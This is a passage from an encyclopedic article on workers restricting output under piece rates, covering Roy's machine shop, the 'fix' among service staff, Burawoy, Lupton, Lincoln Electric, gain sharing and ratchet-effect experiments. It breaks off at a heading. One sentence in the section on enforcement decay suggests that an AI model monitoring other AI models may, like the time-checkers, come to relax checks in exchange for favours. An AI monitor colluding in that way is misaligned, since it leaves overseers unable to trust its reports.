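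When the rate setter discovered a loose rate, he had reason to allow for more deception next time. That produced more stinkers, which gave the operators reason to take still more extra time. Suppose the operators go from taking a quarter more time than they need to taking three quarters more, and the rate setter raises his allowance to match. The rate goes back to 10 cents, and neither side has gained anything. But a nervous newcomer who works at his natural pace now gets 5.7 cents instead of 8. An operator who is honest or bad at pretending therefore loses more money as each side expects more deception.

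The 2012 blog post considers two promises management could have made. A promise never to lower a rate would have removed the reason to stop at the quota, and a promise to raise rates but never lower them would also have helped with stinkers. But either promise would have given operators more reason to work slowly while the rate setter was watching, because a loose rate that lasts forever is worth more than one management may cut next month. The second promise would even have rewarded goldbricking on jobs with fair rates.

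Management could also have timed people who would never do the job for a living and so had nothing to gain from a loose rate. This is expensive, according to the blog post, because somebody has to train them first. They would also have been slower than experienced operators, so the rate setter would have had to guess how much slower.

### Why the men wanted to make the quota

Besides why operators stopped at the quota, there is also the question of why they worked up to it, since they could have taken 85 cents for every hour with much less trouble. Roy addressed this second question in a later paper, *Work Satisfaction and Social Reward in Quota Achievement* (1953).

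Money was an obvious reason. An hour at the quota paid 40 cents more than the guarantee, an increase of almost half. But Roy did not think money fully explained what he had seen. Pendleton and colleagues report that he noticed men working fast for no financial reason he could find, and slowing down when they could safely have earned more. Some changed pace to relieve boredom or tiredness. The same job felt different to Roy on piecework than at the hourly rate.

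Roy concluded that "making out", the operators' term for reaching the quota, had become a game. A man pitted his skill against the clock, and the uncertain outcome held his interest through a dull shift. Operators talked about their earnings all the time, but Roy thought they might really have been "communicating game scores rather than financial success or disappointments". A "stinker" offered no game, because a man knew from the start that he couldn't make the quota.

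Making out was also an act of defiance. An operator who finished his quota early could spend the rest of the shift doing nothing, where the supervisors could see him. On a job loose enough to pay $2 an hour, he could reach the $10 quota for an eight-hour shift in five hours. Finishing early earned him no extra money that day, but it gave him three hours of his own and the satisfaction of having taken them from the company.

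These reasons are hard to separate, since a man who made the quota got the money, the game and the free time together, and on a stinker he lost all three. The times when men worked fast without gaining anything are better evidence that the game mattered, but they are scattered observations by one man. They are enough to cast doubt on the idea that operators were only maximising their pay, though they don't show that a game would have kept anyone at the machine without pay.

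Roy was also responding to Elton Mayo, the Harvard professor who led the later Hawthorne research and had attributed output restriction to sentiment and to workers' failure to understand management. According to Chapoulie, Roy objected in his doctoral thesis that Mayo saw the workers as stubborn patients and never doubted that management's medicine was good. Roy thought the operators' restriction was largely rational, in that they pursued their own aims with the limited information they had. This view is closer to the critics' reading of the bank wiring room than to Roethlisberger and Dickson's, though the game in the 1953 paper leaves some room for sentiment.

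### Did the factory studies anticipate behavioural economics?

Behavioural economics studies how people's decisions depart from those of a perfectly informed, rational and self-interested person. Much of it builds on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. From the 1970s, they showed that people judge outcomes against a reference point and mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, typically at least twice as much, an effect called loss aversion.

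Pendleton and colleagues argue that Roy and other sociologists of the shop floor had already seen much of this. They read the quota as a reference point. Operators treated a good rate as something they owned and could lose, and passed up extra earnings to protect it. Operators also relied on rules of thumb, learned from experience and each other, instead of working out the best pace for each job. A well-known 1997 economics study found that New York taxi drivers behaved similarly, stopping for the day when they could easily have earned more.

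The sociologist Tom Lupton, who worked in a British electrical components factory, described in 1963 how workers there held back finished work from good jobs and handed it in later, when they had worse ones. They called this reserve a "kitty". It kept their weekly earnings stable, and Lupton thought that workers cared more about avoiding a bad week than about earning as much as possible in a good one.

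Loss aversion may not be needed to explain quota restriction. In the calculation above, an operator who weighs gains and losses equally has good reason to stop at 125 points if he expects to stay on the job for at least thirteen working days. If losses count double, seven days are enough. Men who expected to stay for months would have stopped at the quota in either case. Lupton's kitty also has another explanation, since handing in all the work at once would have shown management how loose the rate was. Goldbricking follows directly from a pay scheme that paid nothing extra for the points between 35 and 85.

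Roy observed that men slowed down even when it was safe to earn more. This fits a reference point better than fear of a rate cut, since a man who only feared a cut would have kept going. But the slowdown could also have come from habit, tiredness or doubt that it really was safe, and Roy had no way to separate these explanations. Pendleton and colleagues admit that the sociologists did not use the later labels, and knowing those labels makes it easier to find the ideas in old studies.

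Social explanations are more convincing about where reference points come from, which Kahneman and Tversky left largely open. Roy's workmates told him the limit when he arrived, and anyone who exceeded it faced group pressure of the kind seen at Hawthorne. Individual loss aversion would not give every operator the same number. Workers could also face pressure for accepting too little. At one factory among the ten British engineering firms William Brown studied in the early 1970s, shop stewards disciplined workers who accepted tight rates, because one man's acceptance made it harder for the rest to refuse.

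### One shop in wartime

Few sociologists have seriously disputed Roy's findings, although they rest on one workshop and less than eleven months of work. Chapoulie thinks readers, and to some extent Roy himself, paid too little attention to the date of the fieldwork.

By 1942 the war had brought full employment, after a decade in which many workers had feared for their jobs. Unions had accepted limits on wage increases and promised not to strike. A worker who left one company needed a certificate before another could hire him, and in 1944 that meant a wait of sixty days. A personnel manager looking back in 1946 complained of lateness, absence, idleness and a loss of pride in the work. He wrote that the usual punishments had stopped working, because workers welcomed a suspension as a break and dismissal let them change jobs without the official delay.

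These conditions affected the two kinds of restriction differently. An operator who could not easily leave had more future days on the job to protect, and so more reason to keep to the quota. But the war cannot explain the quota itself, since Mathewson's tyre builders were stopping at 90 pieces more than a decade earlier, when nobody needed a certificate to leave. The war explains goldbricking better, because turning in half of what one could is much safer when the company cannot find a replacement. The same operators would probably have been more careful in 1932. Roy's estimate that the shop lost about half its output may therefore be too high for a factory in ordinary times. His evening shift may also have been slacker than the day shift because it had less supervision.

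Chapoulie warns against applying Roy's detailed conclusions directly to other workers in other periods. He thinks the variety of tactics and the way groups of workers formed and shifted are easier to generalise, and notes that the historian Aimée Moutet found many of the same elements in French engineering works between the wars. The quota also continued after the war in the plant where Roy had worked. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) recounts that the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job there thirty years later and found a ceiling of 140 percent that everybody recognised.

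## Machine-shop staff who helped operators evade the rules

An operator in Roy's machine shop depended on other staff for almost everything except running the machine. A set-up man prepared it for each job, a tool-crib attendant issued the tools, a stockman brought the metal, an inspector checked the pieces, and a time-checker recorded when the job began and ended. Management relied on these staff to keep the operators to its rules. *Efficiency and "The Fix"* (1954), the third paper from Roy's fieldwork, showed that the staff often helped operators break those rules.

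Karlsson (2012), who retells the study, writes that the operators were convinced nobody could make out on piecework by following management's instructions. They had to "fix" the job, and they needed help from all five groups to do it. They hid most of this cooperation from management, which had less control over the shop than it thought.

### What a time-checker could do

Some of the help was simple. A crib attendant could hand over the tools for the next job early, and an inspector could approve the first piece promptly. A time-checker could raise an operator's pay without affecting the work.

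Pendleton and colleagues mention workers who booked jobs late to give the men on the next shift a head start on their quota, and workers who switched between piecework and the day rate according to which paid better. Both tricks depended on what the job records showed.

Suppose an operator in Roy's shop spends four hours on a piecework job, where he makes 400 points, and four hours on a stinker, where he makes 200 and takes the guaranteed 85 cents an hour. With correct records he earns $4.00 on the first job and $3.40 on the second, or $7.40 for the day. If the time-checker records that he changed jobs an hour earlier than he did, the 400 points are still worth $4.00, because piecework pays by the piece. But he is now credited with five hours at the guaranteed rate, worth $4.25, so he earns $8.25 for the same work.

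His recorded output on the first job rises from 100 points an hour to 133, above the 125-point quota that operators kept to because they feared a rate cut. On the stinker, it falls from 50 to 40. A rate setter who consulted these records would think that the first job was looser than it really was, and that the second was tighter or the operator lazier. The company loses 85 cents and some of the information it needs to correct its rates.

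### How new rules wore off

Management responded with a series of rules on tools, blueprints and job records. Under one rule, operators could not get the tools for a new job until they had returned the old ones. The crib attendants enforced it at first but then began to make exceptions, and in the end tools moved around the shop much as they had before.

The rules on blueprints and job records lapsed in a similar way. An operator needed the blueprint to prepare a job in advance, and his pay depended on the job record. Stockmen, inspectors, time-checkers and foremen enforced each rule while it was new, then relaxed it bit by bit until the earlier arrangement was back, and management would then issue another rule.

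The tool rule shows why the staff gave way. It meant more trips to the tool crib for operators, though it looked sensible from an office because tools left beside machines get lost. If the day man and the evening man ran the same job, the day man had to queue at three o'clock to hand in his tools, and the evening man had to queue to collect them.

Suppose that fifty operators work a shift, each changes jobs three times, and the rule adds ten minutes to every change. The shop then loses 25 of its 400 hours of machine time, or about 6 percent. An operator working at the quota loses about 62 cents' worth of output. The foreman, who answers for his department's output, loses a little from every machine, and the crib attendant faces a queue of impatient men, yet neither they nor the operators gain much from a tidy crib.

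The staff also saw the operators every day and the managers who wrote the rules much less often. Staff and operators could trade favours. An operator who got his tools early might not complain to the foreman about late stock, or might save the inspector work by sorting out the doubtful pieces himself. Operators could also make life hard for staff who refused to help, as the wiremen at Hawthorne did when they piled work on the inspector they disliked.

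A checker's choice can therefore be written much like the operator's choice about the quota. Let c be what it costs him to enforce a rule, in extra work, missed targets and bad feeling, and let f be the value of the favours he gets for making an exception. Let d be the chance that management finds out about the exception, and P the penalty if it does. Making the exception is the better choice when

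c + f > dP

When a rule is new, the managers who issued it want to know whether it works, so d is high. Later their attention moves elsewhere and d falls, but the queue at the crib is as long as ever. This would explain why enforcement was strict at first and then decayed, even if nobody changed their mind about the rule. P was probably low throughout, because the company dismissed very few people during the war. Any monitor that works closely with those it checks may face a similar choice, including an AI model that monitors other AI models.

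The staff were not always on the operators' side. In an unpublished paper, Roy described how relations between operators and inspectors shifted between open hostility and near harmony, depending on whether their interests conflicted at the time. Operators sometimes quarrelled even with the set-up men, who were usually their allies. Relations also varied between individuals, and one inspector might get on well with operators whom another could not stand. An operator could count on help from particular people on particular jobs. This arrangement was weaker than a standing conspiracy, but harder for management to find and break up.

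### When breaking the rules raised output

Roy found that the groups also broke management's rules together to produce more, so some of their cooperation increased the company's output.

The guarantee in Roy's shop could make this effect large. For example, an operator who follows every rule might be able to reach only 80 points an hour on a job. That is below the guarantee, so he gives up and turns in 50. If the set-up man lets him run the machine faster and the crib attendant saves him the wait for tools, he can reach 125, and the bonus becomes worth working for. The help raises his potential output by 56 percent but his actual output by 150 percent. His pay goes up by 40 cents an hour, and the company's labour cost falls from 1.7 cents a point to 1 cent.

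On a gravy job, similar help brought the company little or nothing, because the operator was going to stop at the quota anyway. He only reached it sooner and rested longer. The fix therefore helped the company most on badly rated jobs, where it offset some of the harm caused by the rate.

Nobody measured how much output the shop gained in this way. Roy could see that some rules slowed the work, but he could not compare a month when the staff enforced them with a month when they did not. Points also don't measure quality. An operator who runs a drill faster than the instructions allow may produce more good parts, or he may produce parts that later fail in a tank. If the inspector has helped him, nobody can tell from the records which happened.

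Still, others shared Roy's view that factories depended on people departing from their instructions. In the 1970s, sociologists of work wrote of a gap between the work management prescribed and what people actually did. *Postface : Burawoy et la théorie du procès de travail* (Calderón, 2008) recounts their argument that no system of control could close this gap completely, and that productivity and quality depended largely on workers' own commitment. Trade unions have long made use of this through the "work to rule", in which employees slow production by obeying every instruction.

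Roy's findings are also hard to reconcile with Elton Mayo's confidence in management. Management's tool rule slowed the work down, and the men sped it up by evading the rule.

### Burawoy returns to the plant

Michael Burawoy was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago when he took a job in Roy's old plant, a former Allis-Chalmers works according to the American Sociological Association's *Michael Burawoy*. He operated a machine there for ten months at piece rates. He had not set out to follow Roy, and became certain that it was the same plant only when he neared the end of Roy's thesis and saw that Roy's union branch had the same number as his own.

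He published the results in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators were still making out, and expressed their output as a percentage of the normal output for a job. According to Calderón, some were content with 125 percent, while others were satisfied only with the ceiling of 140 percent.

In Roy's day the time-study man was the operators' main opponent, and they fought him at the machine by burning out drills and making extra movements. By the 1970s he had largely disappeared from the shop floor. A methods department set the rates from a distance and seldom cut them, and supervisors interfered less with how the operators worked. The operators still kept to the output ceiling, although much of the threat that had originally justified it was gone.

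Burawoy asked why workers put in as much effort as they did, whereas most sociologists who had looked at such behaviour had asked why they held back. He thought fear of dismissal was not a sufficient explanation and found a better one in the game of making out. Roy had already noticed that the game relieved boredom and gave the operators something to be proud of. Burawoy thought that a man absorbed in reaching 140 percent also accepted, for the time being, that the target was worth reaching, and stopped asking why the company decided what he made and kept the profit. Pendleton and colleagues summarise the claim as one of tacit consent to the rules of capitalism.

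The game also led operators to blame other workers. An operator controlled the speed of his own machine, but he could not make out unless others brought him stock and tools in time, and he got angry with them when they were late. Burawoy argued that these quarrels between workers replaced conflict with management and made it harder for the workers to see themselves as a class with common interests. Roy's operators needed favours from the service staff every day, which also gave the two groups many occasions to quarrel.

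Burawoy attributed consent to other company practices as well as to the game. The company filled better jobs from within, so workers competed with each other for promotion instead of looking elsewhere. Wage bargaining and formal procedures gave them rights and duties, rather like those of citizens, and turned disputes into cases for settlement. His argument held only if management respected the norms governing the choices open to workers.

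### Resistance or consent

The opposing view is that gaming is resistance. The labour historian Jeremy Brecher, writing with a group of researchers on work, presents workers' informal practices as "counter-power", a way to win and keep some control over their work. Management develops ways to increase its own control, and workers find ways round them. Robert Linhart, who wrote about his time as a factory worker in France, went further. In Calderón's reading, Linhart's experience shows that breaking official rules and making up others can create a united group that is critical of the company. Burawoy thought making out had nearly the opposite effect.

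The two sides disagree partly because they compare the workers' output with different baselines. Suppose the normal output for a job is 100, the operators stop at 140, and they could reach 170 if they tried. They produce 40 more than men who do only the minimum, but 30 less than men working flat out. Burawoy was trying to explain the extra 40, and Roy, in his first paper, the missing 30, so both can be right about the same work.

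The rest of the disagreement, about how the game affects operators' loyalties, is harder to settle. An operator who stops at 140 percent and spends the last hour talking looks the same whether he has outwitted the company or come to terms with it. Observing how operators react when management breaks the rules of the game, for instance by cutting a rate that everyone thought was safe, would be more informative. If they act together, the game has probably preserved their solidarity, but if they blame the stockman, Burawoy has the better case. Mathewson's machine gang, which kept holding back its surplus for years after a rate cut, supports the first possibility, but those men worked before the promotion ladders and grievance procedures that Burawoy thought so important.

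In 1982, P. K. Edwards and Hugh Scullion, who studied conflict in British factories, criticized Burawoy more directly for concentrating on consent and paying too little attention to the ways individuals resist, such as staying away from work, quitting or ignoring discipline. This objection is serious because Burawoy studied the plant from beside a machine, and the most dissatisfied workers may have been absent or had already left.

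Burawoy's account of his method partly answers the objection about absenteeism. He rejected the idea that either conflict or harmony lies hidden beneath the surface of every workplace. He saw both as activities that researchers can observe directly and should explain by how a particular workplace organises production. A plant can therefore have both high absenteeism and a popular game, and the absentees do not refute his explanation of why those who turned up worked hard. But if consent depends on how a particular workplace organises production, his findings from one Chicago plant cannot show that most workers consent. Calderón reports that critics thought he had generalised too readily.

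Burawoy later worked as an operator in a Hungarian factory, under state socialism. By his account, the men there worked very hard, though at a slower pace than in Chicago, and nobody exceeded the limits they had chosen together. Production was nevertheless much better organised than in the American plant. A ceiling on output evidently need not make a factory inefficient, and how much it reduces production depends a good deal on what else is slowing the work.

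## Workplaces where restriction was weak

Workers on piece rates did not always hold back together. An employer can discourage restriction by removing either the motive or the opportunity. Workers have no motive if they lose nothing by showing how fast they can work, for example because the employer keeps the piece rate however much they earn. They have no opportunity if a machine sets the pace, or if they have no way to agree on a ceiling and punish those who exceed it. Workers who lack only the opportunity still have a reason to restrict output, and may start as soon as they can.

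### Two British workshops

Tom Lupton, who studied the electrical workers who stored finished work in a "kitty", also worked in a clothing factory, where he found no such collective control. He spent six months in each workplace in 1955 and 1956 and compared them in *On the Shop Floor* (1963, reissued in 2014). He thought earlier researchers had taken management's goals for granted, and he wanted to find out what the workers' own goals were. The podcast Talking About Organizations lists the main differences between the two workplaces.

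| | Wye Garment Company | Jay's Electrical Components |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Weatherproof clothing | Transformers |
| Market | Intense competition, seasonal demand | Little competition, stable demand |
| Labour costs | High | Lower |
| Trade unions | Little involvement | Powerful |
| Lupton's workmates | 18 women and one man | More than 20 men |
| Pay | Mainly by the piece | A complex system with allowances for hold-ups |
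| Contact at work | Little | Constant |

The men at Jay's thought a reasonable day's effort was well below what management expected, and they watched each other constantly. According to Pendleton and colleagues, the men called a rate buster a "job-spoiler". The group punished some offenders severely but occasionally tolerated others within limits.

The pay system at Jay's also let the men influence their pay without changing their output, through allowances for hold-ups that resembled the lost-time claims at Hawthorne. Few of the men fully understood how their pay was calculated, but they had learned by trial and error what kept it steady, such as when to hand in finished work, and they taught this to newcomers.

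The women at Wye were more isolated. They complained about management individually, and they were loyal enough to the company that it could often persuade them not to leave. The lack of a ceiling on output at Wye is therefore poor evidence that they trusted management not to change their rates, since they may have had no way of acting together.

Lupton attributed the difference between the factories to the stability of their product markets. This is plausible, since a firm with steady orders and few competitors can tolerate some slack, and its workers can expect the same jobs to come back. But in the $8 job calculation, holding back paid off within a few weeks even when a rate cut was unlikely, so one season in the clothing trade would have been long enough. Unstable demand is more likely to have stopped the women from forming a group that could enforce a ceiling on output than to have removed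 their reason for wanting one.

Lupton compared only two workshops, and they differed in almost everything, so he could not show which difference mattered. Weak unions at Wye cannot be the whole explanation, because Mathewson found restriction in many plants without unions. The workers' sex may also have mattered. Lupton was one of two men among eighteen women at Wye, so he may have heard less there than at Jay's.

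### Lincoln Electric

Lincoln Electric, a non-union maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, is the best-known American firm to have kept piece rates for a century. According to a University of Alberta timeline, its piece rates date to 1915 and changed after changes in technology. The company's core promise on pay is that a worker who gets faster keeps the extra earnings, and that the company lowers the rate only when the method changes.

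In the $8 job, a worker who sped up from 60 to 75 pieces a day at 13.3 cents each would keep earning $10. If the company then bought a machine that doubled output for the same effort, it could halve the rate to 6.7 cents, and the worker would still earn $10 by making 150 pieces. Such a cut doesn't reduce what workers earn for the same effort, so it gives them no reason to hold back.

The promise is less clear when the improvement comes from the worker. A worker who invents a tool that doubles output has also changed the method, and a lower rate would take away the gain. Lincoln's annual bonus partly covers this case, because employees' suggestions earn points that count towards it (Sharplin, Schuler and Werner, 2018, *The Lincoln Electric Company*).

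The company does cut its piece rate, which PBS NewsHour's *Cleveland company welds job security with profits* described in 2011 as "forever being cut to reflect productivity improvements". Kim Mattina, who had been on piecework there for seven years, said that nobody wanted a cut but there was usually a reason for one, and that she thought it was fair. Her remark suggests that the promise works more like an understanding about which cuts are legitimate than like a fixed rule.

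Workers need a reason to believe in such an understanding. *Working and careers at Lincoln Electric*, a teaching exercise, points to the system's age, which gave the company a reputation for running it well that it could lose by breaking its word. The exercise also suggests that the elected Advisory Board, which has met the chief executive every two weeks since 1914, lets workers report managers' mistakes before they destroy trust.

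The employment guarantee addresses a different fear, that people who work fast will work themselves out of a job. After three years, employees are guaranteed at least 30 hours a week as long as they meet quality standards. The company laid nobody off when sales fell by a third in the recession after the 2008 crash. It could still cut hours from the normal 45 to 30. The Fabricator's *Lincoln Electric announces cost saving measures* describes a downturn in which the company also moved people to other work and offered about 2,900 Cleveland employees a voluntary departure scheme.

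On its own, the guarantee could make restricting output more attractive, because workers who expect to stay have more to lose from a rate cut. It therefore helps only if workers also believe the promise on rates.

Lincoln has paid the bonus every year since 1934. The first bonus was about 25 percent of wages, and Solman's *Yes profit sharing no layoffs* gives the 2012 average as $34,000. The company puts a third of its earnings into a pool and divides it according to each person's wages and a performance rating from the supervisor.

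The profit share gives an individual little reason to work harder. If a worker adds $900 to the company's earnings, the pool grows by $300, and an equal share among 2,900 people is about 10 cents each. The profit share does more to offset a rate cut, because a third of the company's saving goes into the pool. If a cut saves the company $4 a day, employees as a group lose $2.67 a day. The rating gives each worker a stronger personal reason to perform well, but a supervisor, like a rate setter, can judge only the work that people let him see.

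Piece rates can also tempt people to rush and produce bad work. At Lincoln, workers can lose the employment guarantee for poor quality, and Sharplin and colleagues put the cost of products failing in customers' hands at 0.04 percent of revenue. This penalty lets the company encourage speed without high repair costs, though it does not remove the fear of a rate cut.

It is hard to say how much of Lincoln's success comes from weak restriction. Output per employee more than doubled between 1934 and 1941, just after the bonus began. But annual sales rose from about $4 million to $24 million in the same years, and a factory usually becomes more productive when it is busier. The company claims that its productivity has been more than twice that of other manufacturers since 1945, and Sharplin and colleagues write that outside information tends to support this. But nobody has compared what its workers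 produce with what they could produce, the way Cardella and Depew did with envelopes.

The company also attracts unusual workers. Mattina thought perhaps a third of people could survive on piecework. Another employee told PBS NewsHour that many newcomers "don't make it", and a different worker said he ate lunch at his workstation to save time and thought more than half the factory did the same. Suppose a third of workers would make 150 pieces a day under any pay system and the rest would make 90. An ordinary factory would average 110 pieces per worker, while a firm that kept only the fast workers would average 150, even if its pay system motivated nobody.

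Other firms have often studied Lincoln but seldom copied it. John Stropki, Lincoln's chief executive in 2011, said the system was harder to manage than others, especially in a recession, when managers had to find ways to keep everyone employed. Frank Koller, a journalist who wrote a book about the company, thought American unions had chosen steady wages over steady employment. Norm Berg of Harvard Business School blamed investors, many of whom would rather receive the bonus money themselves. *Working and careers at Lincoln Electric* suggests that institutions in other countries probably make the system impossible there. An imitator would also lack the reputation that makes workers believe that rates won't be cut, and could earn it only by keeping its rates through several bad years.

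### Sharing the gains of a whole plant

Joseph Scanlon developed another approach in the 1930s. Under a Scanlon plan, joint committees of workers and managers review suggestions for improving the work. Management measures changes in productivity across the plant and pays everyone part of any saving as a monthly bonus, according to *Time rates tighten their grip on manufacturing industries* (Carlson, 1982), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is a form of gain sharing, which means paying employees a share of the savings they help to make.

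Such a plan removes much of the reason to hide a shortcut but gives workers little financial reason to reveal it. On piecework, a worker who reveals a shortcut may get a lower rate, so it is safer to keep it secret and have an easier day. When pay depends on the whole plant's results, the job has no rate of its own to cut. But if a shortcut saves $3,000 a month in a plant of 300 people, and the formula returns half of the saving to them, the person who thought of it receives only $5 a month. The committees therefore have to encourage workers to speak up by offering recognition and a say in how the work is done.

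Management can also bring the ratchet back by raising the baseline after a good year. Everyone in the plant then has a shared interest in avoiding very good years. In the envelope experiment, participants judged as a group did not act on such an interest until they could talk to each other. Scanlon committees meet regularly, which helps employees pool ideas but would also make it easier to agree to limit output.

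There is little evidence that gain sharing overcomes restriction. Carlson gives no output figures for plants with a Scanlon plan. She reports productivity gains from some programmes that involved workers in decisions, but not all of those programmes linked pay to results. Group pay is not enough by itself, since the men in the bank wiring room shared the proceeds of every extra connection and still stopped at two units. The executives in Mathewson's study made strong claims for group bonuses, but their workers contradicted them.

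### Hourly pay and machines that set the pace

Most American factory workers were already on time rates in the 1940s, and incentive pay became less common after that. Carlson cites surveys that put the share of production workers on incentive pay at 30 percent in 56 industries in the mid-1940s, and at 27 percent in manufacturing as a whole in 1958. She also compared 37 industries that employed about a quarter of the country's manufacturing production workers. The median share of workers on time rates in these industries rose from 75 percent in 1961–68 to 82 percent in 1973–80, though the change was uneven across industries.

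| Industry | On time rates, 1961–68 | On time rates, 1973–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum refining | 99% | 99% |
| Motor vehicles | 98% | 98% |
| Meatpacking | 66% | 90% |
| Glass containers | 62% | 88% |
| Leather tanning | 48% | 55% |
| Men's suits and coats | 25% | 25% |
| Basic iron and steel | 33% | 20% |

Incentive pay was mostly found where workers controlled the speed of the work. A sewing-machine operator can work faster or slower, and her output is easy to count. But crude oil flows through a refinery almost continuously whatever the operators do, and in a car plant the assembly line largely sets the pace. In the industries that traditionally used incentive pay, employers had between $3,000 and $13,000 of equipment and other fixed assets per worker, against a median of $25,000 for all the industries Carlson compared. Steel was the main exception. Its union reportedly wanted incentive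 pay for every worker, the companies wanted to limit it, and an arbitration panel ordered each of the eleven largest companies to extend it to at least 85 percent of production and maintenance employees.

Machine pacing removes most of the opportunity to restrict output. A man on an assembly line cannot quietly do three quarters of what he could, because the unfinished work would pile up in plain view. Workers can still stop a machine or damage it, as the men at Midvale did when Taylor tried to speed them up. Someone also has to set the line's speed, which gives workers a reason to make the present speed look like the limit.

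Hourly pay removes one motive for restriction, the fear of a lower piece rate, but it does not stop management from asking for more output. Mathewson's bearing inspector was on time pay when he learned that each target he met led to a higher one. Some factories combined hourly pay with production standards under a system called measured daywork, so workers still had an interest in how management set the standard.

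Employers may have changed their pay systems for reasons other than stopping restriction. Carlson emphasises machines and the cost of running incentive plans. Foremen spent their time recording interruptions and settling complaints, and every new method required new standards. If managers failed to revise the standards, a plan could become "demoralized", meaning that workers earned a lot for little effort. In the glass container industry, companies and unions agreed that the plans had become cumbersome and costly, and they moved many workers to hourly pay in exchange for a general rise that left nobody worse off. In Britain, piecework lasted longer in some trades. Hart and Roberts (2013) report that two thirds of skilled and semi-skilled workers in engineering and metalworking earned piece rates from the 1920s to the 1960s.

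Hourly pay gives people less reason to work hard. Carlson does not estimate how much output is lost as a result. She notes that incentive pay declined while productivity growth in manufacturing was slowing, but many other things changed in those years. Cardella and Depew list eight studies, published between 1984 and 2016, that found higher productivity under piece rates than under fixed pay. An employer who gives up piece rates to end restriction may therefore lose more output than it gains. The loss should be small where a machine sets the pace.

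### When other employers want the same workers

A worker who can easily change employers may have less to fear from showing what he can do. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested this in a laboratory experiment, where competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. Each worker had high or low ability and chose high or low output in each of two periods. The firm in effect charged the worker a high or low rent for the job, as a taxi company charges a driver for a cab. Without competition, many high-ability workers chose low output in the first period to avoid a high rent in the second.

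Suppose an able worker gains $10 by producing more now but then has to pay $25 more in rent. If there is only one firm, the worker does better to hold back. If a second firm will take a worker of proven ability at the lower rent, the first firm cannot charge the higher one for long, and the worker can take the $10. Charness and colleagues also found little restriction when competition favoured the firms. This is probably because able workers then had no low rent to protect, since rival workers would accept the high one.

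The experiment is good evidence that competition can remove people's motive to hide their own ability. However, its workers simply chose between two levels of output and had no workmates to punish them. In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri, which Cardella and Depew describe, most workers revealed their ability even without competition. But the participants playing managers seldom raised able workers' quotas, so workers had little reason to hide their ability.

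*The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*, by Macleod and Kenemoto, shows that competition for experienced workers makes efficient piece rates possible when the hidden fact is the worker's ability. A good salesman, for example, takes his ability with him to the next employer. Factory workers often hide how long a job takes or a quicker way of doing it, and this knowledge may have no value elsewhere. A drill operator gains nothing at another firm from knowing that a certain job has a loose rate at this one. Gibbons had shown that no piece rate is efficient when the firm cannot tell how difficult the job is. Together, the two results may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less popular in many manufacturing jobs.

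Evidence from outside the laboratory fits this only in part. Allen and Lueck's 1999 study of contracts between American landowners and tenant farmers found little sign of a ratchet effect, though Cardella and Depew doubt that its method could have detected one. Bellemare and Shearer (2015) found that workers at a tree-planting firm slowed down in a trial period when low output could earn them a higher piece rate later. Outdoor piecework evidently does not prevent workers from restricting output when they can influence the rate for a particular job.

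Competition can even make restriction worse. Carmichael and MacLeod (2000), in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*, show that restriction is inevitable in competitive environments when workers can find new techniques that raise output. Cooperation between workers and their firm fails because a rival firm can copy a technique without having promised anything to the workers who developed it.

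Suppose a firm pays 10 cents a piece and its workers make 80 pieces a day, earning $8. They find a better method, make 120 and earn $12. A former employee opens a competing shop, teaches new workers the method and pays them 7 cents a piece. They earn $8.40 a day, still more than the $8 earned under the old method, and each piece costs 3 cents less in wages. The first firm now has to cut its rate or lose customers, even if it would rather keep its word. Workers who expect this keep the method to themselves.

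This is also a reason to doubt that fierce competition at Wye made the women trust their rates, because competition would have put more pressure on the company to cut them.

### The cotton spinners' price lists

Carmichael and MacLeod found that firms could use piece rates to win workers' cooperation in some settings without competition. They cite Lincoln Electric and the cotton spinning industry of nineteenth-century England. *When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman 1995) studies the spinners of Lancashire, whose unions and employers negotiated lists of prices for each grade of yarn, size of machine and speed of production. The Bolton and Oldham lists set the earnings of three quarters of the county's spinners. Employers moved pay 5 to 10 percent above or below the standard as trade rose and fell, but they did not change the lists.

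Huberman models the problem as a game in which the spinners choose whether to work at full effort or restrict output. If they work at full effort, the employer chooses whether to keep the rate or cut it.

| What happens | Spinners' ranking | Employer's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, employer keeps the rate | Best | Second |
| Full effort, employer cuts the rate | Worst | Best |
| Spinners restrict output | Second | Worst |

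If an employer and his spinners deal with each other only once, the employer will cut the rate, so the spinners restrict output from the start. Both sides end up worse off than if the spinners had worked hard and the employer had kept the rate. Suppose instead that they deal with each other for several years, and that the employer gains £6 a year from each spinner by keeping the rate. If he cuts it, he gains £10 that year and £3 in every later year, because the spinner holds back. After two years he would have £13 from cutting the rate and £12 from keeping it, but after three years he would have £16 and £18. An employer who expects to need the same spinners for three years or more therefore does better by keeping the rate.

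A competitor who paid less could still have changed this calculation, as in the example of the former employee. The lists prevented that because they applied across a whole district. The industry was concentrated in a small region, and by the middle of the century spinners were moving less, so workers and employers could see who broke the agreement and punish them. Huberman writes that community standards, rather than courts, enforced the lists.

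From about 1850, greater effort by workers contributed significantly to productivity growth, and earnings rose. The evidence that restriction was weak is indirect, because nobody measured how fast the spinners could have worked. But it covers a large industry over several decades, so it is better evidence than Lupton's two workshops for the idea that stable rates remove the motive to hold back.

Many of the first spinners in Fall River, a cotton town in Massachusetts, came from Lancashire and tried to defend standard rates as spinners did there. They had more chances of other work than spinners in Lancashire and moved often between mills, regions and occupations. Rates were still less stable than in Lancashire, and employers went on cutting them throughout the century, so competition for workers was not enough to protect rates. Spinners and employers did not stay together long enough to build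 the reputation that the Lancashire lists depended on.

The Lancashire spinners' ability to act together helped hold employers to a rate, after which the spinners had less need to hide how fast they could work, whereas the men at Jay's used theirs to hold each other to a ceiling on output. Stronger cooperation between workers therefore does not always mean more restriction. But the lists had grown up around one kind of spinning machine, the mule, and Huberman argues that they made it hard for the industry to switch to ring spinning, which required a different organisation of work.

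## Closer observation and relative pay

The Lancashire price lists took decades to establish and depended on employers who kept their word. A quicker option for an employer who suspects workers of holding back is to watch them more closely, so that they have less chance to work slowly unnoticed. Another is to pay each worker by comparison with the others. This seems to make time study unnecessary, because the group's own output sets the standard and anyone who beats it earns more. A study of a phone factory in China shows how close observation can fail, and a study of a British fruit farm shows how relative pay can fail.

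### Students on the assembly line

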